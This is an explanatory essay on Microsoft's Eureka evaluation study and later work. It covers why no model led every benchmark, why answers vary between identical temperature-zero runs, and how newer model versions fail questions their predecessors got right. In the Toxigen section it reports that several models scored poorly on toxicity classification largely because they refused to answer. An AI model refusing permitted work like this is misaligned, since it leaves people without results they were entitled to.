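# The Eureka findings on non-determinism and backward incompatibility in AI models

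## The Eureka study and its finding that no model is best at everything

Eureka is an open-source framework for evaluating large AI models that take text or images as input and write text in reply. Microsoft Research released it in September 2024, together with a set of eight tests (Eureka-Bench) and a report on how 12 leading models did on them. In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that no model was best at everything. They also found that many models gave different results when the same prompt was repeated, and that newer versions failed on examples their predecessors had got right. Developers have since replaced all 12 models, so the scores are out of date, but the questions about how to measure a model still apply.

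A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A run is one complete pass of a model over the set, and it usually produces a single number, such as the percentage of correct answers. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they pick each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random that pick is. At zero the model should always pick the most likely token, so two runs should match, but often they don't. The Eureka team therefore ran most of its tests three times at temperature zero and reported the mean. On the largest tests, where two runs differed by less than half a percentage point, the team reported only one run.

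### Why the team distrusted single scores

By 2024, developers were reporting scores above 85% on many of the benchmarks usually reported at model launches, such as MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). New models improved on old ones by a point or two. Balachandran and colleagues pointed out that nobody can tell from such scores whether AI progress has slowed or the tests have become too easy to measure it. Microsoft's *Eureka*, the team's blog post about the study, adds that a model with a very high score may have memorised the test or learned to reproduce the errors in its answer key.

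Leaderboards have a different problem, which is that they average results across skills. The blog post compares model developers to triathletes with limited training time, who focus on one discipline and settle for being adequate in the others. Two such athletes can finish in the same time with different strengths, so their finishing times alone don't show which is the better swimmer.

The team addressed this by disaggregating scores, which means reporting them by subcategory or test condition instead of as one average. A subcategory groups questions by content, such as business or science. A test condition is a way of posing the task. For example, the same maze can be presented as a picture, as text or as both, and a model may do much better with one form than another. The Eureka software supports this kind of analysis by splitting an experiment into steps (preparing the prompts, querying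 the model, extracting the answer from the output, scoring it, breaking down the scores). It logs the output of each step so that other researchers can check whether a low score came from the model or from a flawed answer-extraction script.

The team wanted Eureka-Bench to consist of tests on which models could still improve. As a rule of thumb, it included a benchmark if at least roughly half of the models scored below 80% on it or on an important condition within it.

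| Benchmark | Task | Prompts | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMeter | Order shapes by depth or towers by height | 1,086 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on depth, Gemini 1.5 Pro on height |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions about images | 900 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, depending on the prompt |
| Image Understanding | Name and locate objects pasted into photographs | 10,240 | Gemini 1.5 Pro on naming, GPT-4o on locating |
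| Vision Language Understanding | Read maps, mazes and grids | 13,500 | GPT-4o on maps and grids, Gemini 1.5 Pro on mazes |
| IFEval | Follow instructions on format and length | 541 | Llama 3.1 405B, marginally |
| FlenQA | Reason over texts of up to 3,000 tokens | 12,000 | Llama 3.1 405B lost least as texts grew longer |
| Kitab | List an author's books that meet given conditions | 34,217 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the measure |
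| Toxigen | Detect toxic statements and avoid writing them | 10,500 | GPT-4o on the two together |

The 12 models came from six families: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Mistral, and the open model Llava. Eureka tested seven of them on the four image benchmarks and nine on the four text benchmarks.

### Where the lead changed hands

GeoMeter is the simplest case. For each image, the model has to order either overlapping shapes from top to bottom (depth) or towers of blocks by height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50.7% of the depth questions correctly, against 47.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini led on height by 32.0% to 28.7%. Claude leads on the combined score, 48.7% to 46.2%, because 986 of the 1,086 images are about depth. All of these scores are low. The sample questions offer six options, so random guessing would score about 17%, and three of the seven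 models scored below that on height.

The evidence for the height result is also weak. A gap of 3.3 points on 100 images is about three questions, and a different 100 images could easily have reversed it. The paper's error margins cover only variation between runs on the same images, not variation from the choice of images.

On MMMU, which model led depended on the wording of the prompt. With the standard prompt, which asks for the answer straight away, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 2.2 points, though it led in only two of the six disciplines, business and engineering. The team then tested the top model of each family with a prompt that told it it was an expert in the subject and asked it to think step by step. GPT-4o gained 8.3 points and Claude gained 4.3, and GPT-4o came first by 2.1 points.

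In Image Understanding, the leader depended on which tasks were included in the average. Gemini 1.5 Pro won the most individual comparisons in naming objects and judging their position, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the higher average on those tasks, 80.83% to 79.47%. The team then added object detection, where the model has to give the coordinates of a box around each object. Every model scored poorly on this task, and the best score was 13.1 out of 100. GPT-4o and Llava did better than the others, which changed the overall ranking. GPT-4o moved into first place with 61.85%, and Gemini fell to fourth.

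Toxicity produced the widest split. Half of the Toxigen task is to classify statements about groups of people as toxic or neutral. The GPT models, Mistral Large and the two smaller Llama models all scored above 84%. The Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B did much worse, and often trailed by more than 40 points on toxic statements compared with neutral ones, in large part because they refused to answer. In the other half the model continues a series of statements, and a second model grades the result for toxicity. Here Mistral Large and GPT-4 1106 Preview, both good detectors, wrote the most toxic text, while the Claude models wrote little. (The grader was GPT-4 1106 Preview, which therefore marked its own work too.)

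Balachandran and colleagues name GPT-4o as the only model that did well at both detecting toxic text and avoiding writing it. That is a little generous to GPT-4o, because they report that Llama 3 70B also scored above 84% on detection and wrote little toxic text. GPT-4o stood out for its more even accuracy across toxic and neutral statements, while Llama 3 70B was 10 to 15 points less accurate on the toxic ones.

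### How much of the finding survives scrutiny

According to the paper's summary, no single model beats all others on most tasks. This is a stronger claim than "no model is best at everything", which requires only that every model lose at least once. With eight benchmarks and dozens of subcategories, even a model that was truly best at everything would probably lose somewhere by chance.

The study's design favors both claims. The study tested only four models (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) on both the image and the text benchmarks. Llama 3.1 405B handles only text, so it could not have been best at everything. The team also left out saturated tests, where all the scores bunch near the top, and so kept the ones where models can differ visibly. The differences it found are real, but they are weak evidence of how much the models would differ in everyday work. The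 team acknowledged that the study did not cover mathematics or planning.

Eureka's summary charts count every model within 2% of the best result as one of the best. If the 2% means percentage points, several of the split leads become ties, including the Image Understanding averages and GPT-4o's 0.7-point lead on maps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are repeatedly among the best. The results therefore suggest a small leading group, in which each model has some weak spots, more than they suggest 12 specialists.

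Some of those weak spots are too large to dismiss, though. GPT-4o, the obvious candidate for best overall, trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost seven points on depth, over nearly a thousand images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 19.8% of its accuracy on FlenQA as the texts grew longer, while GPT-4o lost 8.5%. When the models listed books from memory that had to meet one condition, 41% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's titles met it, compared with 55% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Every serious contender has at least one clear loss, so the finding holds for this group of models, even if several of the individual examples are shaky.

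### The case for one general ability

The opposing view is that models differ mainly in how good they are overall. The best evidence for it is *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It applies principal component analysis to a large table of models' scores on different benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest.

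The first component captured about half of all the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative for vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the title. The remaining components looked like noise. Many models had not been tested on many of the benchmarks, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the common pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

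A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks in a pair. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79).

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that about one in four pairs of models swaps places from one benchmark to another, and most of those swaps will be between models with similar scores. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Eureka instead compared the most advanced models of each family, all released within about nine months, so general ability varied little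 and specialisation accounted for more of the differences between them. The general factor also appears in Eureka's comparison across generations, where GPT-4o beat the older GPT-4 Vision Preview by between 3% and 20% on the image tasks.

Why the general factor exists remains an open question. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability raises every score, with a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. The triathlon comparison would also lead us to expect such a component.

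### Where the claim stands in late 2026

Both patterns persist in current models. The Epoch Capabilities Index rates models' general ability on a single scale, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Lee also split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

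The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index that combines nine evaluations. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October with the top score in only four of the nine. Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra still beat Fable 5.2 on agentic scientific research, robotics and building 3D scenes.

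These leaders differ most in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and allows a model to decline to answer. The firm counts the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and its hallucination rate is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at its maximum effort setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort. If each model missed 40 questions out of 100, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Carbon about four. The rate does not measure how much a model knows. Despite its high rate, GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than every other model except Fable 5.2.

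Hallucination rates have very little effect on the overall index, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding wrong answers 5% of the weight in the current version. If the firm enters 100 minus the hallucination rate, the 48-point gap between the two models makes a difference of 2.4 points on the index. That is enough to change the order of closely ranked models near the top, but a reader can't see it from the total. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, 4%, but it scored 50 on the index when this version came out, eight points behind the leader.

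## Non-determinism across identical runs

Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate, because any temperature above zero makes the choice of tokens partly random. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated each prompt 20 to 30 times at temperature 0.7 and got a different text almost every time. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini still produced about five to seven different texts per prompt, and a small Llama model produced two or three. Eureka measured the variation that remains at temperature zero.

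A model can reword its explanation between runs and still choose the same option. Atil and colleagues (2025, summarised in *PromptResponse*, 2026) therefore calculated two agreement rates, one for the raw text and one for the answer extracted from it. Their five models changed their answers as well as their wording, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at settings that should have ruled out any change. Eureka looked only at outcomes, so harmless rewording doesn't affect its figures.

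### What Eureka measured

The Eureka team drew random samples from four of its benchmarks: 150 questions each from GeoMeter, MMMU and IFEval, and 130 from Kitab. It asked every model each question three times, with the same prompt and the temperature at zero. It also fixed two settings that should not matter at temperature zero: the seed, which is the starting point of the random number generator, and top_p, which it set to 0.95 to limit the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

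None of the four tasks needs a second model to grade the answers. On Toxigen, Balachandran and colleagues traced the variation in Mistral Large's toxicity scores between runs to the grader, GPT-4 1106 Preview.

On three of the benchmarks, the team could mark each answer as correct, incorrect or, on GeoMeter and MMMU, invalid. The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which the three runs did not all give the same outcome. A dash means the team did not run the model on that benchmark.

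| Model | GeoMeter | MMMU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 26.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.3% | 10.7% | – |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 5.3% | 21.3% | – |
| GPT-4 1106 Preview | – | – | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 0.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | – | 3.3% |
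| Llama 3 70B | – | – | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large | – | – | 0.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate on MMMU means that 39 of the 150 questions got mixed outcomes. The paper describes Gemini and the older GPT-4 models as the least stable on all four tasks, but its tables show that Gemini was more stable than any of the GPT models on GeoMeter. GPT-4o was very stable on MMMU but among the least stable on GeoMeter. A low rate on one task is therefore poor evidence that a model will be stable on another.

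Kitab answers are lists of books, which are scored as percentages rather than marked right or wrong. For each question, the team calculated a standard error, which estimates how far the mean of the three runs might be off because of run-to-run variation, and then averaged these errors over all questions. For the share of listed books that met the condition, the average standard error was 4.9 points for GPT-4 1106 Preview and about 4.2 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. It was 0.25 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.14 for Mistral Large and zero for the two 70B Llama models.

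### Why a steady average hides unstable answers

A model's average score can look fairly stable across identical runs even when its results on individual questions change. GPT-4 Turbo's three runs on GeoMeter had a mean score of 30.2% and a standard error of only 1.74 points, but they produced mixed outcomes on 29 of 150 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro on IFEval is a more extreme case, with a standard error of 0.44 points and mixed outcomes on 21 questions.

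The averages are steady because some questions go from wrong to right between runs while others go from right to wrong, and these changes mostly cancel out. If 29 questions with 2–1 splits vary independently, the score of a single run will typically be off by about three questions, or two points. On a benchmark ten times as large, with the same share of unstable questions, it would be off by only about 0.7 points, although the individual answers would be no more reliable.

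Researchers who want to rank models can tolerate this variation between runs because they care about the average score. It's a bigger problem for a developer whose product depends on particular prompts. The variation can also be mistaken for regression when someone compares an old model with a new one.

### The entropy measure, and what three runs miss

The paper also reports entropy, which measures in bits how mixed the outcomes for a question are. If outcome *i* turns up in a share *pᵢ* of the runs, the entropy is

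H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Three matching outcomes give an entropy of zero. A 2–1 split gives −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits. Three different outcomes, which are possible only where the scoring has three categories, give log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

The team averaged these entropy values over all questions in the sample. For Gemini on MMMU, 26% of the questions had a split and the rest had zero entropy. If all the splits were 2–1, the average would be 0.26 × 0.918 = 0.239, which matches the reported 0.24. Two three-way splits among the 39 split questions would have raised it to 0.25. Entropy therefore adds almost no information to the disagreement rate here, because it is that rate multiplied by 0.918.

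The paper mistakenly gives the maximum entropy for IFEval as 1.5 bits. An IFEval answer either follows all the instructions or doesn't, and two outcomes have at most one bit of entropy, which they reach only when they are equally common. Three runs can't split evenly, so the maximum is 0.918 bits. The paper also gives two different entropies for GPT-4o on MMMU, 0.1 in the text and 0.01 in the table. The table is right, because by the same arithmetic a disagreement rate of 1.3% implies an entropy of 0.012.

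A more serious limitation is that three runs detect only some of the unstable questions. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance that all three runs are right is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the question will look stable in 73% of three-run tests. It would still look stable in 59% of five-run tests and 35% of ten-run tests. If every unstable question were like this one, the 14% of IFEval questions that looked unstable for Gemini would mean that about half of the questions were unstable.

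The scoring also misses some variation. On MMMU, a model that chooses option B in one run and option C in the next counts as consistent if both answers are wrong. With 150 questions, sampling error means that a measured rate of 26% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 19% to 33%, and a measured rate of zero with a true rate of up to about 2%. The zeros for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large are good evidence that these models were very stable on IFEval as the team ran them, but they don't prove that the models are deterministic.

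### Why temperature zero is not enough

Balachandran and colleagues listed three possible causes: rounding on the GPUs (the chips that run the models), changes of hardware between runs, and mixture-of-experts designs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, while a dense model uses all of its parameters every time. The team particularly suspected the mixture-of-experts design. The two 70B Llama models and Mistral Large, which are dense, barely varied between runs, while there was speculation that the less stable commercial models used mixture-of-experts designs.

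Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit this explanation. It is also dense, but it varied on 3.3% of IFEval questions and varied about as much as GPT-4o on Kitab.

A year later, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the US AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better explanation, which begins with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose digits this way, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. Horace He, who wrote the article, added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

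A model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token, and their order can change between runs. When He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. The article therefore rules out the order in which GPU cores finish as the main cause, although many engineers had assumed it was.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The software divides the work among the cores in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size. When the batch is small, the software may split a single sum across several cores so that none sits idle, which changes the order of the additions. The same prompt sent twice, a minute apart, can therefore produce slightly different probabilities.

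Usually this has no visible effect, because the most likely token is much more probable than the others, but it can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four small models while varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts were about the same size in all four models. This suggests that some models are less stable than others because they encounter more near-ties, or because they write longer answers and so have more chances to select a different token. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two answers can diverge further.

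Thinking Machines demonstrated variation across identical runs with Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 runs continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Thinking Machines then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. So a mixture-of-experts design doesn't by itself make a model's output vary.

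The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the fixed version. Improving the attention component cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. He had not put much effort into optimising the code, so further work could probably reduce the slowdown.

I would treat batch size as the leading explanation, though the direct evidence is one model and one prompt.

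Nobody outside the companies can check whether the commercial models in Eureka varied for this reason. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Nicholson's small Llama model varied, since it ran alone on one GPU with a batch size of one. Caching may be the reason. Serving software can reuse earlier calculations for a prompt it has already processed, which can also change the order of the sums.

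### Variation in cost

The Eureka team studied repeated runs again in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on eight tasks, including mathematics, calendar planning and navigation. Five of the nine were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Most models answered each question five times.

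The study found that the number of tokens varied a lot between runs of the same question, even when all five answers were right. The variation was greatest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since developers pay by the token, they can't predict what a given request will cost, even if they can rely on the answer.

The team also calculated worst-of-5 accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if all five runs are correct (pass^k with k = 5). It was 10 to 20 points below average accuracy, depending on the model and task. These figures aren't comparable with the 2024 ones, because the team wanted varied answers and ran six of the models at temperature 1.0 and DeepSeek R1 at 0.6. It set no temperature for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The gap therefore includes deliberate randomness, and is closer to the variation people see at ordinary settings than to the variation that remains at temperature zero.

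### Commercial models at temperature zero in 2026

Some newer models still vary at temperature zero, and the amount of variation differs widely between models. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, had models write the same small program up to 50 times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced identical code every time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced identical code in only 30% to 64% of runs, depending on the experiment, and Mistral Medium wrote 50 different programs in 50 runs.

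Whether this variation mattered depended on the task. In ten runs in the programming language Rust, Opus 4.6 wrote six versions of the program, which differed in things like variable names and comments, and all of them passed every test. Mistral Medium's 50 Python programs all worked too, but only 31 of its 50 Rust programs compiled. A developer who tried it once in Rust could have judged it capable or incapable of the job, depending on the run.

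*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. Over five runs at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same series of actions every time. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different series per question, and Llama 3.1 70B, which had a disagreement rate of zero on IFEval in Eureka, averaged 2.3. The two studies measured different things, and an agent's runs can diverge at many more points, but the contrast is another reason not to treat stability as a fixed property of a model.

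In the broadest of these tests, *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models graduate-level economics problems, five times each. On average, a model's final answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times over the five runs. In a pilot, DeepSeek R1 changed its answer on about one problem in five. Some of this variation may come from OpenRouter, the gateway Akimitsu used, which can send successive requests for the same model to different providers, each with its own hardware and software.

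Akimitsu's results also show that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem made all types of model less accurate. Reasoning models changed their answers between runs slightly more often, while models without a reasoning mode became more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

### Fewer models accept the setting

This kind of test is getting harder to run. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists temperature and top_p as unsupported unless the user turns reasoning off, which is possible on smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k, and some values produce an error. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, doesn't let users of its Kimi K2.6 service change temperature or top_p. Neither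 OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's list of baseline settings mentions a seed.

A researcher may not notice that the temperature setting has no effect. OpenRouter ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, so a study that reaches the model this way can report "temperature zero" even though the model ran at its default. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* describes a similar problem with Gemini 3 Pro, which at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7. The researchers found that the service did not fully apply the temperature unless they also set top_p below 1.

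Several leading models don't let users set the temperature, so nobody outside the companies that run them can repeat Eureka's test as designed. Outsiders can still send the same prompt many times at the default settings, but they can't tell how much of the variation is deliberate. Researchers can separate deliberate variation from the rest in models that accept a temperature setting. They can do this best with open models on their own hardware, where they also control the batch size.

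## Backward incompatibility between model versions

Answers can change between runs of the same model, and they also change when a developer replaces it with a newer version. The newer version can have a higher average score and still fail questions that the older one answered correctly. Balachandran and colleagues therefore compared older and newer models question by question.

### Progress, regress and negative flips

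Progress is the share of all examples on which the new version does better than the old one, and regress is the share on which it does worse. The remaining examples count as "no change", including questions both versions get wrong. Where answers are either right or wrong, doing better means switching from wrong to right. Kitab's percentage scores can differ slightly for trivial reasons, so Balachandran and colleagues counted only differences of at least 10 percentage points there.

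For right-or-wrong scoring,

change in average score = progress − regress

Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The new one gets 12 of those 60 wrong but gets 15 of the other 40 right, so it scores 63. Progress is 15%, regress is 12%, and the average rises by the difference, three points. An update that fixed three questions and broke none would raise the average by the same amount, so the averages alone can't distinguish the two updates. The change in average doesn't equal progress minus regress for Kitab, because the count ignores small differences and treats a 10-point loss the same as a 90-point loss.

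A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The example has 12 negative flips. Regress divides them by all 100 questions, which gives 12%, while the negative flip rate divides them by the 60 questions that the old model got right, which gives 20%. The two measures differ most when the old model is weak. If it got only 10 of 100 questions right, regress can't exceed 10%, even if the new model gets all ten wrong and the negative flip rate is 100%. Yan and colleagues, who defined the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), divided by all examples instead, so their figure is the same as regress.

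Neither measure counts a switch from one wrong answer to another. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that these switches matter too, because users may have learned to work around the older model's mistake.

### Why lost answers matter

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to people who take advice from an AI system. Besmira Nushi later co-wrote the Eureka report. The paper's example is a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

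The researchers tested this with a game in which crowd workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

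After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. The workers did better than before if the new version made no new errors, but if it made errors on different objects, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Accepting every recommendation would by then have earned a cent per object, so the workers' outdated knowledge was hurting their performance. Their performance later stabilised.

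Language models rarely fail in patterns as tidy as "blue squares", so the game is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size. Balachandran and colleagues give two further reasons to care about regress, which don't depend on what users have learned. Developers may have to rewrite prompts they carefully tuned to the old version. And where a model's output feeds into other software, new kinds of error can make the whole system worse even when the model itself has improved.

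### Eureka's version comparisons

The Eureka team compared Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3 70B with Llama 3.1 70B. It compared GPT-4o with GPT-4 1106 Preview on text and with GPT-4 Turbo on images.

Kitab scores each list of books in several ways. Satisfaction is the share of the listed books that meet the condition, and completeness is the share of all qualifying books that the model lists. The strictest score counts only perfect lists. Each cell shows progress first, then regress.

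| Old and new model | Satisfaction | Completeness | Perfect lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1% / 19.1% | 16.8% / 11.7% | 2.2% / 1.3% |
| GPT-4 1106 Preview → GPT-4o | 26.4% / 17.0% | 11.5% / 20.1% | 2.5% / 1.1% |
| Llama 3 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% / 16.6% | 12.1% / 9.6% | 1.6% / 0.8% |

GPT-4o did better than its predecessor on satisfaction more often than it did worse, but on completeness it regressed on 20.1% of queries and progressed on only 11.5%. The switch would probably have helped a developer who wanted a few reliable suggestions and hurt one who wanted a full bibliography. Results for perfect lists hardly changed in any model family, mainly because such lists were rare to begin with.

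The 10-point threshold filters out fewer small changes than it seems to, because if only five books qualify, one title more or less changes completeness by 20 points. Some of the regression is also run-to-run variation rather than an effect of the new version.

On MMMU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus in all six disciplines, yet it regressed on 5% to 15% of the questions, depending on the discipline. Regress was highest in science (about 10%) and in technology and engineering (about 15%), the two disciplines with the lowest scores. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by 0.4 points, or about four of the 900 questions. The two models succeeded on different questions, but similar rates of progress and regress in every discipline cancelled out, so the scores alone could easily have led a developer to conclude that the models were interchangeable.

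On IFEval, GPT-4o progressed on 37.9% of the instructions about punctuation but regressed on some about length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet regressed by more than 5% in six of the nine instruction types, and by about 10% in the worst, which asks for combined responses. I'd put less weight on these figures because the 541 prompts average only about 60 per type, so a 10% regression is about six prompts.

Some of these pairs are arguably different products rather than versions of one product. Claude 3 Opus, for example, was the largest model of its generation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model of the next. Balachandran and colleagues respond that they were measuring what happens when a developer switches an application from one model to the other, and developers do make these substitutions.

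This answers the practical question, but it doesn't show that updating a model damages it, because two unrelated models with the same average would also fail on different questions. The Llama pair is the fairest test because both models are the same size. It had the lowest regress of the three pairs on every Kitab score, but satisfaction still got worse on one query in six.

### Negative flips in open models

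Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of models that more clearly count as updates. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and each has 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sheng and Lu ran every model at temperature zero on two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives negative flip rates as shares of the questions the old version got right.

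| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

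The average score rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 0.6 points. The net change was small, but Llama 3.1 got 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong, and it correctly answered about 259 that Llama 3 had missed.

The highest rates need careful interpretation because the models scored close to 25% on GPQA, which is what random guessing would give on its four-option questions. Many of the old versions' right answers were therefore probably lucky guesses that a new version shouldn't be expected to repeat. The old versions' confidence supports this explanation for multiple-choice tests. When an MMLU-Pro question that flipped to wrong is paired with one that stayed right, the old version was less confident about the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval the figure was 44% to 64%, not much better than chance,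 so luck is a weaker explanation there, although this evidence is thin because each update had only 10 to 17 flips.

These are also small models from 2023 to 2025, and Sheng and Lu tested them without a reasoning mode.

### Newer models as judges

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested more recent models on a task that researchers increasingly give to AI: grading how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. They counted a grade as correct if it matched the human assessor's.

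With a simple prompt, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regress of 6.7%, and switching in the other direction produced a regress of 21.8%. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini produced a regress of 28.0%. The regress between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which were released close together in 2026, was only 2.3%.

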